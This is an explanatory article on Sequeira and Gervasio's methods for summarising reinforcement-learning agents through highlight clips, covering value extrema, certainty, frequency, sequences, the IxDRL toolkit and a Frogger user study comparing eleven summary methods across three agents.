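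However, a moment of minimum value may not look like trouble to a viewer. Restarts have low values because the next lilypad is far away. Each clip extends ten steps either side of the chosen moment, so a clip centred on a restart begins with the end of the previous frog's turn, which could be either a death or a successful landing on a lilypad.

The test has two weaknesses. If all values are equal, every state meets both definitions, and if they are all similarly high, the differences mean little. A state with only one recorded next state always counts as a minimum or a maximum, since one of the two values must be at least as large as the other. This can't have happened often in Frogger, where only eleven of the 348 states the best agent visited were minima or maxima.

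### The most likely path from a minimum to a maximum

Clips of single moments show little of how an agent gets from one situation to another. The *sequence* element is a longer stretch of play that starts at a local minimum and ends at a local maximum.

To find one, the software draws a network in which each state is a point and each recorded transition is an arrow. It then uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding the shortest route through a network, to find the most likely path from the minimum to each maximum. The probability of a path should be the product of the probabilities of its steps:

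$$p(s_0,s_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \hat{\pi}(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\,\hat{P}(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_t)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the share of visits on which the agent took the action, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimated probability that the next state followed. The paper prints a sum instead of a product, probably by mistake. For two steps, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would add up to 1.7, which can't be a probability, whereas their product is 0.72.

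The software then multiplies each path's probability by the value of the maximum it leads to and chooses the path with the highest result. A path with probability 0.3 to a state with value 4,999 scores about 1,500, so it is chosen over a path with probability 0.5 to a state with value 2,000, which scores 1,000. If there are several sequences, the summary shows the longest. Sequeira and Gervasio capped it at 80 steps, or about 19 seconds, close to the length of four ordinary clips.

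A sequence is meant to show the agent's strategy, including how it gets out of a poor position. Its main weakness is that it has to end at a maximum. An agent that drowns on most attempts can still cross safely in one sequence, and the viewer sees only that one. For the agent that avoided the river, the highest maximum was beside the water, so a sequence ending there would make the shore look like its destination. That would be accurate, but a viewer might assume the clip had stopped too soon.

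The network can also join steps that never followed one another. The agent cannot distinguish road from grass, so an arrow recorded in one place may lead into one recorded somewhere else.

Minima and maxima are only one choice of endpoints. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that users could pick their own, for example to see how the agent gets from a rare state back to a familiar one.

### Some agents have few such moments

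The number of elements differed widely between the three Frogger agents. The *optimised* agent was tuned to play well, the *high-vision* agent reacted to cars that were still far away, and the *fear-water* agent avoided the river.

| Element | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Infrequent states | 8 | 20 | 35 |
| Certain states | 33 | 10 | 2 |
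| Uncertain states | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Local maxima | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Local minima | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sequences | 28 | 8 | 6 |

These agents played the same game and learned with the same algorithm, so the differences between them come from their vision, rewards and starting values, and some chance in training. The differences matter because a summary of one element normally contained four clips. The high-vision agent had only two maxima and the fear-water agent only two certain states, so at least two of the four clips would have to repeat a state the viewer had already seen.

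A large number of elements doesn't guarantee useful clips either. The fear-water agent had the most uncertain states, and it was especially uncertain on the logs. But it had stopped jumping onto logs by the test games, so clips from those games could not show what it was most uncertain about.

### Picking clips that differ, and marking the moment

When there are more candidates than the budget allows, the software prefers the most extreme ones, such as the most frequent of the frequent states. Like HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, it also tries to keep the clips from looking alike, but Sequeira and Gervasio have it score the whole set at once. When a new candidate arrives, the software considers dropping each clip in turn and keeps the set with the highest

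$$\max_{i \ne j} d(s_i,s_j) \times \min_{i \ne j} d(s_i,s_j)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two moments on a scale from 0 to 1. For Frogger, they used the difference in game score, so that the clips would come from different stages of a game.

Suppose a summary is limited to three clips. It already contains moments with rescaled scores of 0, 0.1 and 1, and a new candidate has a score of 0.5.

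| Clips kept | Largest distance | Smallest distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The software drops the moment at 0.1, which nearly duplicates the one at 0. The largest distance favours a wide range, and the smallest distance penalises near-duplicates.

The rule depends on its measure of distance, and game score is a crude measure. Two identical hops onto a lilypad count as very different if one comes early in a game and the other late. A death and a narrow escape at the same score have a distance of zero, so a set containing both gets a product of zero. If an agent's score never changed, every possible set would tie. Sequeira and Gervasio mention that $d$ could instead measure how different two moments look, which would solve the problem with the identical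 hops.

Viewers also need to know which part of a clip matters. While trying out their videos, Sequeira and Gervasio noticed that people sometimes couldn't tell what a clip was meant to highlight, because so much can change from one step to the next. So they made each clip fade in before the key moment and fade out after it. The ten steps on either side still provide context, but the key moment is the clearest.

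### The version for neural networks

Counting states is impractical for agents that use neural networks, so the group rebuilt the framework around the networks' outputs. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) described five measures, called dimensions. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) described seven. Each dimension has a value from −1 to 1 at every step of play.

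| Dimension | How the software computes it | What a high number means |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Predicted future reward, rescaled across all recorded games | The agent rates its situation highly |
| Confidence | 1 − 2 × evenness of the action probabilities | One action dominates |
| Goal conduciveness | Slope of the predicted value over the last few steps | Prospects are improving |
| Incongruity | Reward plus discounted new value, minus the previous value | Things went better than predicted |
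| Riskiness | Best minus worst Q-value, or a substitute based on action probabilities | The choice of action matters a lot |
| Stochasticity | Spread of the range of rewards predicted for each action | The same action can turn out differently |
| Familiarity | Agreement between several models that predict the next state | The agent has experience of this situation |

Confidence uses the same evenness formula as before. Four equally likely actions give −1, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.76. The formula now uses the trained policy's probabilities instead of counts from training, so past exploration no longer makes a decisive agent look uncertain.

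For agents with Q-values, riskiness is the same as the importance score from HIGHLIGHTS. For agents that learn action probabilities directly, the software uses the gap in probability between the two most likely actions. The 2023 paper suggests that this gap could identify situations where one action is especially undesirable, but the gap leaves out the least likely action. If an agent splits its choices equally between three actions and never takes the fourth, riskiness is −1, the lowest possible value, even if the fourth action would be fatal.

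Not every agent supports every dimension. Stochasticity requires an agent that predicts a range of possible outcomes, and familiarity requires several models of the environment. Sequeira and Gervasio recorded 1,000 runs from each of three agents: one that plays the Atari game Breakout, one that controls a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and one that commands a small army in StarCraft II. Only the Hopper agent supported all seven dimensions.

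The three agents had clearly different profiles when the researchers averaged each dimension over all the runs. Hopper's estimates of the value of its situations averaged above 0.5, while the other two agents' averages were negative. The StarCraft agent had medium confidence, close to 0. Hopper's confidence averaged −0.8, although it performed best at its task. Its confidence in moving its foot joint rose to about 0.3 as it prepared to jump. This confidence was lowest in mid-air, when the foot has little effect, so low confidence may just mean that the choice doesn't matter.

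These profiles are weak evidence about differences between agents, because each agent had its own game and learning algorithm. Hopper's confidence also comes from a different formula, because its actions are continuous amounts of force. The value dimension rescales each agent's predictions to its own range, so a high average doesn't mean one agent is better than another.

Comparisons within a single game are more informative. Sequeira and colleagues sorted 1,000 runs of one StarCraft agent into seven groups, using only the dimensions and not who won. In one group, the agent captured a building that gave it aircraft and used them to destroy the enemy's headquarters. Its average value there was 0.04 and its confidence 0.36. In another, it acquired tanks and then wandered around, with a value of −0.71 and a confidence of −0.37. The agent had evidently not learned what to do with tanks, which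 could not be seen from its overall record of 36% of runs won, 25% lost and the rest timed out.

The Breakout runs also fell into recognisable groups. In 70 of them, the agent broke through the sides of the wall and bounced the ball along the top, destroying the bricks from above. Sequeira and Gervasio chose five groups because the group sizes were more convenient, although the sorting procedure favoured fourteen on statistical grounds, so the number of behaviours is partly their decision.

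SRI International's newer *IxDRL* toolkit can still make highlight videos. According to its documentation, it cuts a clip wherever a dimension is unusually high or low compared with its average, and users can set the number of clips, their length and the fading. It can also pick clips separately for each group of runs, so a StarCraft summary could include both the aircraft and the idle tanks. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 paper tested whether people understand an agent better after watching such clips.

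## The Frogger experiment: three agents and eleven kinds of summary

Sequeira and Gervasio used their seven elements to make eleven kinds of summary, then showed the summaries to people online and asked what they thought of the three Frogger agents. They wanted to know whether viewers' beliefs about an agent depend on the summarisation method, and which methods lead to correct beliefs. Two of the agents had a deliberate flaw for viewers to notice.

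### The game and the agents

A player has three lives and must get two frogs onto lilypads to finish a level. The next level clears the lilypads and speeds up the cars and logs. The player loses a life if a car hits the frog, if the frog jumps into the water or rides a log off the screen, or if the level takes more than 100 moves. Standing still is not allowed, so an agent that doesn't go forward has to move in another direction.

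| | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees cars in its own lane within | 60 pixels | 140 pixels | 60 pixels |
| Sees cars in the next lane within | 40 pixels | 120 pixels | 40 pixels |
| Reward for drowning | −200 | −200 | −10,000 |
| Starting Q-values | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Average level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
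| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| Total lives lost in 2,000 test games | 3,460 | 4,326 | 6,000 |

The high-vision agent imitates a machine with badly calibrated sensors. It treats the lane ahead as blocked when a car is still three moves (120 pixels) away to the side, and it often waits at the road until its moves run out. Cars hit it fewer times in total than they hit the other two agents, but its caution didn't make crossing any safer. Judging by the average levels, cars hit roughly one of its frogs for every five that reached the river, compared with about one for every sixteen for the optimised agent.

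The fear-water agent simulates a system whose designer chose the wrong rewards. Its penalty for drowning is twice its reward for reaching a lilypad. It crosses the road, stops at the strip of grass before the river, and moves around there until a car hits it or its moves run out. It lost all three lives in every test game.

Even with a 10,000-point penalty for drowning, crossing the river can be worthwhile for a skilled agent. The optimised agent landed about seven frogs per game and drowned about once. At that success rate, each attempt would still earn roughly 2,900 points on average under the penalty. But an agent has to drown many times before it gets that good, and the fear-water agent lost the full 10,000 points each time. It also started with Q-values of 0, while the other two agents started with values of 5,000, which encouraged them to explore by making every untried move look about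 as good as reaching a lilypad. Since Sequeira and Gervasio changed both settings at once, the experiment can't show how much of the fear-water agent's failure comes from the penalty.

The researchers deliberately chose a simple game to find out which moments help viewers before moving on to harder tasks. Frogger suits their questions unusually well because the screen divides into strips that each demand a different skill. A viewer can say that an agent is good on the road and bad on the river. Most real tasks don't divide so neatly, so the results may not carry over to them.

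### The eleven methods

Six of the eleven methods each used one kind of moment, three combined opposite extremes, one combined all six kinds, and one showed a single longer stretch of play.

| Method | What the summary contains | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | Local maxima of value | 4 clips |
| Minima | Local minima of value | 4 clips |
| Certain | States where the agent nearly always takes the same action | 4 clips |
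| Uncertain | States where it spreads its choices over all the actions | 4 clips |
| Frequent | States it visits often | 4 clips |
| Infrequent | States it rarely visits | 4 clips |
| Maxima–minima | Two of each | 4 clips |
| Certain–uncertain | Two of each | 4 clips |
| Frequent–infrequent | Two of each | 4 clips |
| All | One of each of the six kinds | 6 clips |
| Sequence | A likely path from a minimum to a maximum | 1 stretch of up to 80 steps |

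The All summary ran for about 30 seconds instead of the usual 20, so any difference between it and the other methods could come from its length as well as its variety.

None of the eleven kinds of summary was HIGHLIGHTS, and none used random clips, so we can compare the elements with one another but can't tell whether any of them does better than choosing moments at random. As with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, viewers of the same method seem to have watched the same videos, so the results are better evidence about those videos than about the method.

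### What the viewers did

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $7.50. Participants read the rules next to a looping video of a frog that dodges cars, hops across logs and reaches a lilypad. They then took a five-question quiz and averaged 4.2 correct answers.

A pilot study had suggested that eleven methods would be too many for one person, while showing only one would waste the effort of learning the game, so each person saw six, chosen at random. For each method, the page showed three videos side by side, one per agent, in random order. The questions appeared once all three had played, and viewers could replay the videos as often as they liked.

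The videos hid the level, the score, and the remaining moves and lives. The instructions said each set of videos showed three new players, although the same three agents appeared every time. Viewers also didn't know that the players were programs. They were supposed to judge how each player would do in general, not just how it did in the clips.

The researchers discarded the answers of five people who got two or fewer quiz questions right or finished in under six minutes. That left 77 people and between 36 and 50 sets of answers for each method.

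Several features of this procedure could have affected the answers. Participants received the same pay for good and bad answers, whereas viewers in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments earned a bonus for each correct choice. The average participant spent about 20 minutes on the whole survey. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent would presumably watch more carefully and know more about the task.

Sequeira and Gervasio are more concerned about the side-by-side layout. A viewer who sees a mediocre player next to a terrible one may rate the mediocre one too highly, so the ratings mix the effect of an agent's own clips with the effect of the agents shown beside it. They also suspect that viewers filled in what the clips left out with their own ideas of how a normal person plays Frogger. The looping video probably encouraged this, since everyone had watched a frog cross the river before seeing an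 agent that never does. By the sixth set, some viewers may also have recognised the frog that stays on the grass, despite what the instructions said about new players.

### The questions and the ground truth

Viewers answered five questions about each set of videos. For the first two, they ticked parts of the screen: the river, the grass between the road and the river, the road, or the bottom row of grass. They answered the other three on a scale from 1 to 5.

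| Question | Answer | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Where does each player normally spend more time? | One or more regions | Average share of game time in each region |
| Where does each player need more practice? | Any number of regions, or none | Average deaths in each region, leaving out lives lost by running out of moves |
| "The player is capable of reaching advanced levels" | Agreement, 1 to 5 | Average level reached |
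| "The player needs help to be better at the game" | Agreement, 1 to 5 | Average lives lost per game |
| How confident were you in these answers? | 1 to 5 | None |

The ground truth for practice is the most doubtful of these. It leaves out 70% of the high-vision agent's lost lives, because that agent mostly lost them by running out of moves. The river is the one part of the game the fear-water agent has never learned, but this agent has no deaths there, so a viewer who correctly ticks the river moves the answers further from the ground truth. Most of this agent's deaths count towards the middle strip of grass, because it usually stands there before a car hits it.

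The level question is about what a player is capable of, but the ground truth is how far it got within the limit of 300 steps per game. The optimised agent lost only 1.7 lives per game on average, so at least 42% of its games must have stopped at that limit with a life left. It could presumably have gone further in those games.

Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent or working alongside it. The Frogger questions only partly meet that standard. Four have answers the researchers can check, but the viewers never had to act on what they believed.

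### Measuring how far the answers were from the truth

For the two questions about regions, Sequeira and Gervasio used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares two sets of proportions. Suppose an agent spends half its time on the road and half on the river, but viewers' answers are split evenly between the road and the grass. Now someone tosses a coin to pick one of these two sets, draws a region from it, and asks you to guess which set it came from. If the region is the road, you learn nothing. If it is the river or the grass, you know the answer for certain. You learn the answer half the time, so the divergence is 0.5. It would be 0 if the two sets matched and 1 if they had no region in common. In symbols,

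$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of proportions and $H$ is entropy, here with logarithms to base 2.

Viewers could tick several regions, so the researchers first had to turn the ticks into proportions that add up to 1. They used a *Boltzmann distribution*, which gives region $i$ the proportion

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

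where $x_i$ is the share of viewers who ticked the region and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how strongly the formula exaggerates differences. They converted the ground truth in the same way.

This conversion loses some information. Each region gets 25% whether every viewer ticks all four regions or nobody ticks any. On the practice question, viewers who all think the player needs work everywhere therefore produce the same result as viewers who all think it needs no practice.

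It can also magnify small differences. With $\tau = 1$ and shares between 0 and 1, the divergence could never reach 0.2, but the published values for the time question go up to 0.77, so the conversion must have been much steeper. With $\tau = 0.05$, for example, if 60% of viewers ticked one region and 50% ticked another, the conversion would turn those shares into a split of 88 to 12. A high divergence may therefore only mean that the wrong region came first by a small margin.

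For the level and help questions, Sequeira and Gervasio rescaled the ratings and the performance figures to run from 0 to 1 and treated each as a bell curve. They then measured how little the two curves overlap, using the *Hellinger distance*, which is also 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 when the curves barely overlap. *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance* (2020) gives the formula for its square:

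$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of the two curves, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their spreads, and $H$ now stands for the distance rather than entropy.

The formula penalises a difference in spread even when the averages agree. Suppose viewers' ratings have the same average as the agent's performance and a spread of 0.25. The distance is 0 if the agent's performance also has a spread of 0.25, 0.62 if its spread is 0.05, and 0.99 if its spread is 0.0001.

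This matters a lot for the fear-water agent, which reached level 1 and lost three lives in every game, so its performance had no spread. Unless viewers almost all gave the same answer, its distance would be close to 1 whatever they believed. The published distances for this agent, 0.98 or 0.99 for all eleven methods, are therefore weak evidence of whether viewers understood it.

Sequeira and Gervasio also compared the agents with one another, because viewers had seen them side by side. They converted the three agents' average ratings and their performance into two sets of proportions, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets. This tests whether viewers saw the right differences between the agents, even if they rated all three too high or too low. It also avoids the problem with spread, since it uses only averages.

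### The method changed what viewers believed

The researchers tested whether viewers' answers depended on the summarisation method before checking whether those answers were right. For the questions about regions, they counted how many viewers of each method ticked each region. The table gives the size of each effect as *Cramér's V*, which is 0 if the method made no difference and 1 if it completely determined the answer. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant (p < 0.01 was the threshold).

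| Question | Agent | River | Middle grass | Road | Bottom grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Optimised | 0.52 | – | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Time | High-vision | 0.65 | – | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Time | Fear-water | – | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Practice | Optimised | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.46 | – |
| Practice | High-vision | – | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Practice | Fear-water | – | – | 0.35 | – |

The method had a significant effect in 16 of the 24 cases. The tests treat all the answers as independent, although each viewer gave six sets of answers, so the weakest effects are less certain than they look. The large effects would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

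On the time question, Minima and Uncertain differed most often from the other methods. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that viewers need to see an agent in difficult situations to judge where it spends its time. A simpler explanation for some of these differences may be that viewers reported where the clips took place, without forming any view of the agent's habits. The largest effect in the table was for the high-vision agent and the bottom row of grass, where Minima stood out. This agent's minima were much like the optimised agent's, which came at restarts and in the bottom corners of the screen. People who watch four clips of a frog at the bottom of the screen will naturally say that it spends time there.

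On the practice question, Infrequent differed most from the other methods, mainly because of the high-vision agent.

The ratings are better evidence that the clips changed viewers' opinion of an agent's skill, because no clip shows directly whether a player could reach an advanced level. The researchers measured this effect with *epsilon-squared*, roughly the share of variation in the ranks of viewers' ratings that is associated with the summary method. For the level question, it was 0.32 for the optimised agent and 0.39 for the high-vision agent. For the help question, the values were 0.33 and 0.40. Minima and Uncertain again changed the answers most.

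For the fear-water agent, the summary method had a significant but small effect on both questions (epsilon-squared = 0.07), presumably because this agent plays so monotonously that its clips look much the same whichever method picks them. Viewers' confidence did not clearly depend on the method (p = 0.047, above the 0.01 threshold), although their opinions of the other two agents did.

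## Which summaries gave viewers a correct picture of which agent

The same kind of clip could give viewers an accurate picture of one Frogger agent and a badly wrong picture of another. When Sequeira and Gervasio asked where each agent spends its time, viewers of the Minima clips gave the least accurate answers of any group about the optimised agent (a divergence of 0.45) and the most accurate about the fear-water agent (0.03). On the practice question, Infrequent clips led to a near-perfect answer for the optimised agent (0.00) and the worst answer for the high-vision agent (0.75). Maxima–minima clips led to the worst answer for the optimised agent (0.47) and the best for the high-vision agent (0.03).

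The table gives the divergences for every method except All, the mixture of all six kinds of moment. Lower numbers mean more accurate answers.

| Method | Time: optimised | Time: high-vision | Time: fear-water | Practice: optimised | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Minima | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
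| Certain | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Uncertain | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Frequent | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Infrequent | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Maxima–minima | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Certain–uncertain | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Frequent–infrequent | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
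| Sequence | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

If viewers with no opinion ticked all four regions equally often, their divergence would be 0.55 for an agent that spends all its time in one region and 0.31 for an agent that divides its time equally between two. A score of 0.70 is therefore worse than what viewers with no opinion would score.

### Viewers tended to name the places they had seen

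Most of these reversals make sense once we know where on the screen each agent's clips took place.

| Moments | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | On a log, facing a lilypad | Much the same | Beside the water, with a car behind |
| Minima | Restarts and the bottom corners | Much the same | Surrounded by cars |
| Certain | Mostly on the river | Much the same | Avoiding cars on the road |
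| Uncertain | Trapped by cars near the edges of the road | On the road near the left edge | On the logs, where it no longer goes |
| Frequent | On the road and among the logs | On the road, with cars in view | On the road and the middle grass |

The practice question is the clearest case. The correct answer is the river for the optimised agent and the road for the high-vision agent, because that is where each mostly died. Maxima and Certain clips show both agents largely on the river, and the high-vision agent's Infrequent clips show it on a log near the left edge. Viewers who have seen a frog only on the river will probably name the river, which is right for the optimised agent (divergences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.00) but wrong for the high-vision agent (0.47, 0.63 and 0.75).

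So viewers could get a good score without understanding much. The Maxima clips show the optimised agent doing well on the river, about to land on a lilypad, yet viewers' answers about where it needs practice almost perfectly matched where it died. They may have thought the river is the hard part for anyone, or just ticked what was on the screen.

The fear-water agent's Minima clips had a similar effect. This agent usually crosses the road on the right until it reaches the top lane, then moves left to avoid cars. Its lowest-valued state is being surrounded by cars, so these clips show it on the road, where it spends much of its time. Viewers did very well on the time question (0.03). But most of the agent's deaths count towards the middle strip of grass, and on the practice question viewers of the same clips had the worst result in the table (0.80). Viewers who answered "the road" to both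 questions would produce this pattern.

For the high-vision agent, the Uncertain clips did best on the time question (0.04). This agent sees cars from far away, but most lanes flow from left to right, so near the left edge of the screen it can't see the cars about to drive in and has no settled way of acting. Clips of these moments show it on the road, where it spends most of its time.

Viewers did more than repeat locations. For the optimised agent on the practice question, a mixture of Maxima and Minima scored 0.47, higher than Maxima (0.01) or Minima (0.35) alone. The contrast between the clips may explain this. Two show the frog about to succeed on the river and two show it at the bottom of the screen, so viewers may have concluded that the river was not its problem. That is a sensible inference from those four clips, but it is wrong because this agent drowns more than once per game on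 average, which the clips of its best moments don't show.

Other results fit neither explanation. The high-vision agent's Frequent clips should show it on the road, but the divergence on the time question was 0.55. The fear-water agent's Maxima clips show it on the grass, where most of its deaths occur, but viewers scored 0.54 on practice, about what they would have scored with no opinion.

### Why clips of only good or only bad moments mislead

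The skill ratings raise a different problem because viewers can't answer them by naming a place. The next table gives the Hellinger distances for two of the agents. Every method scored 0.98 or 0.99 on both questions for the fear-water agent, and this result needs to be discussed separately.

| Method | Level: optimised | Level: high-vision | Help: optimised | Help: high-vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
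| Maxima | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Minima | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Certain | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Uncertain | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Frequent | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Infrequent | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Maxima–minima | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Certain–uncertain | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Frequent–infrequent | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Sequence | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

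On the level question, Maxima gave the best result for the optimised agent (0.27) and one of the worst for the high-vision agent (0.95). Minima gave the worst result for the optimised agent (0.56) and the best for the high-vision agent (0.48).

The high-vision agent's main weakness is waiting at the road until its moves run out. A clip of it on a log facing a lilypad looks much like a clip of the optimised agent in the same position, and leaves out the games in which the high-vision agent never got that far. Its true average level was only 2.0, near the bottom of the scale, so errors as large as 0.91 to 0.96 must be overestimates. Viewers of Maxima, Certain, Infrequent and Sequence clips all made this mistake. Those summaries all tend to show the agent after it has crossed the road, or while it crosses successfully.

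Clips of bad moments caused the opposite mistake. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, viewers of Minima and Uncertain clips underestimated the optimised agent. The agent's minima are mostly restarts, which follow successes as well as deaths, so clips of them repeatedly show a frog at the bottom of the screen but contain little evidence of failure.

Good moments therefore suit a good agent and bad moments a weaker one, but viewers can't choose between them on that basis because they are watching the clips to find out which kind of agent it is. Similarly, Sequeira and Gervasio note that most earlier methods picked moments when the agent excels, and argue that a summary also needs moments of difficulty because these suggest where the designer should step in.

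We can use these numbers to compare methods for one agent, but not to compare agents. The level reached varied less from game to game for the high-vision agent (a spread of 0.4 levels) than for the optimised agent (0.7), and the Hellinger distance is larger when viewers' answers are more spread out than the agent's performance. Suppose the levels reached cover a range of five and viewers' ratings have a spread of 0.25, or one point on the five-point scale. Viewers whose average was exactly right would then score 0.28 for the optimised agent and 0.49 for the high-vision agent. The best published scores were 0.27 and 0.48, so both may be about as good as anyone could do, even though 0.48 looks poor.

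### What pairs of extremes, frequency and sequences added

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing both extremes gives a more accurate view than showing one. Averaging each method's ten scores (three for time, three for practice, and the four for level and help in the table above) gives a rough check of this.

| Kind of moment | One extreme | The other extreme | Two clips of each |
|---|---|---|---|
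| Value | Maxima, 0.45 | Minima, 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Certainty | Certain, 0.45 | Uncertain, 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Frequency | Frequent, 0.28 | Infrequent, 0.50 | 0.26 |

Each pair has a better average than either of its methods alone. The average is crude because it mixes two measures of distance, and the margins over Uncertain and Frequent are tiny. Still, someone who doesn't know what kind of agent they have would lose little by choosing a pair, whereas Maxima, Certain or Infrequent alone could badly mislead viewers.

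The advantage is most consistent on the help question. For the optimised agent, Certain scored 0.41 and Uncertain 0.37, but their mixture scored 0.04. Frequent–infrequent also scored 0.04, while its halves scored 0.26 and 0.11. Maxima–minima scored 0.14, while its halves scored 0.31 and 0.40. For the high-vision agent, every pair did at least as well as the better of its halves.

However, the correct answer to this question is odd. The optimised agent lost 1.7 lives per game on average. If the researchers rescaled lives lost from a range of 0 to 3, the "correct" rating for the statement that this agent needs help is about 3.3 out of 5, slightly above neutral. Viewers who saw the agent succeed twice and struggle twice might well choose a similar rating, but so might viewers who had no idea. Anyone who recognised it as the best of the three agents and said firmly that it needed no help would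 have scored worse.

#### Frequency

Frequency did best overall, as Sequeira and Gervasio also concluded. They explain that frequent states show how the agent usually behaves and infrequent ones help show where it fails. On the practice question, Frequent–infrequent scored 0.01, 0.04 and 0.44 for the three agents. The 0.44 is the best score for the fear-water agent, and the other two scores are within 0.01 of the best for their agents.

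They also credit this pair with showing where an agent spends its time, but their own numbers are less favourable. The pair scored 0.03 for the optimised agent, 0.30 for the high-vision agent and 0.50 for the fear-water agent. Frequent clips alone worked well for two agents and badly for the third. Infrequent clips alone had the worst average of any method, which is unsurprising because they show the agent in places it rarely visits.

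#### Sequence

The Sequence summary was excellent for the optimised agent on both questions about regions (0.01 and 0.01). This agent often crosses the whole screen, so one crossing is a fair sample of what it does.

The high-vision agent also crosses sometimes, but one successful crossing does not show the times it ran out of moves, and viewers greatly overrated the level it could reach (0.91). Sequeira and Gervasio still recommend sequences when viewers have little time, mainly because sequence viewers compared the agents well. These viewers were also the most confident on average, although they were often wrong about two of the three agents.

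### How well the claim about single methods holds up

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single method "provides a complete understanding of every agent in all possible situations of a task". This is almost certainly true, since 20 seconds of video could hardly give a complete understanding of anything. A more useful claim would be that no method gives even a roughly correct picture of all three agents.

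On the questions about regions, the best method was different for each agent.

| Question | Best for optimised | Best for high-vision | Best for fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Sequence (0.01) | Uncertain (0.04) | Minima (0.03) |
| Practice | Infrequent (0.00) | Maxima–minima (0.03) | Frequent–infrequent (0.44) |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random variation would usually produce a different winner for each agent even if all the methods were equally good. Stronger evidence is that most winners did very badly on other agents. Every method has at least one score of 0.60 or more among the ten used for the averages above.

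The claim that no single method suits all agents is weaker when each question is considered separately. On the time question, Certain–uncertain was never the best method, but its scores of 0.18, 0.14 and 0.13 were tolerable for all three agents. On the practice question, Frequent–infrequent was at or near the top for every agent. On the help question, Certain–uncertain was best or tied for best for both agents with meaningful scores.

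A person who wants to know one thing about an unknown agent might manage with one method, as long as it is the right one for that question. Problems arise when one summary has to answer every question. Certain–uncertain was the safest choice for time, yet it scored 0.35 and 0.74 on practice for the optimised and fear-water agents. This is compatible with Lage and colleagues' 2019 finding that people reconstructed an agent's policy differently in different contexts, and that summaries matching the way they reasoned could improve their performance.

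#### How much could be chance

Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether viewers' answers differed between methods, but they ran no significance tests on the divergences, so nobody can say how large a gap between two divergences must be to be meaningful.

Converting ticks to proportions makes this worse. Suppose 42 people watch a summary of an agent that spends all its time on the road, and 21 of them tick the road, 17 tick the river and nobody ticks anything else. With τ = 0.05, a plausible but unpublished setting, the divergence is 0.07, which would be one of the better scores in the table. If four of the people who ticked the road had ticked the river instead, it would be 0.71, one of the worst.

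In the tests on the ticks themselves, Minima stood out from the other methods on the time question in how many viewers ticked the river and the road for the optimised agent, and the middle grass for the fear-water agent. Viewers of Minima clips did answer differently, so the first reversal is probably real. Infrequent also stood out on practice, for the optimised agent on the river and for the high-vision agent in three of the four regions. Maxima–minima did not stand out anywhere, so the switch from 0.47 to 0.03 is the least secure of the three reversals.

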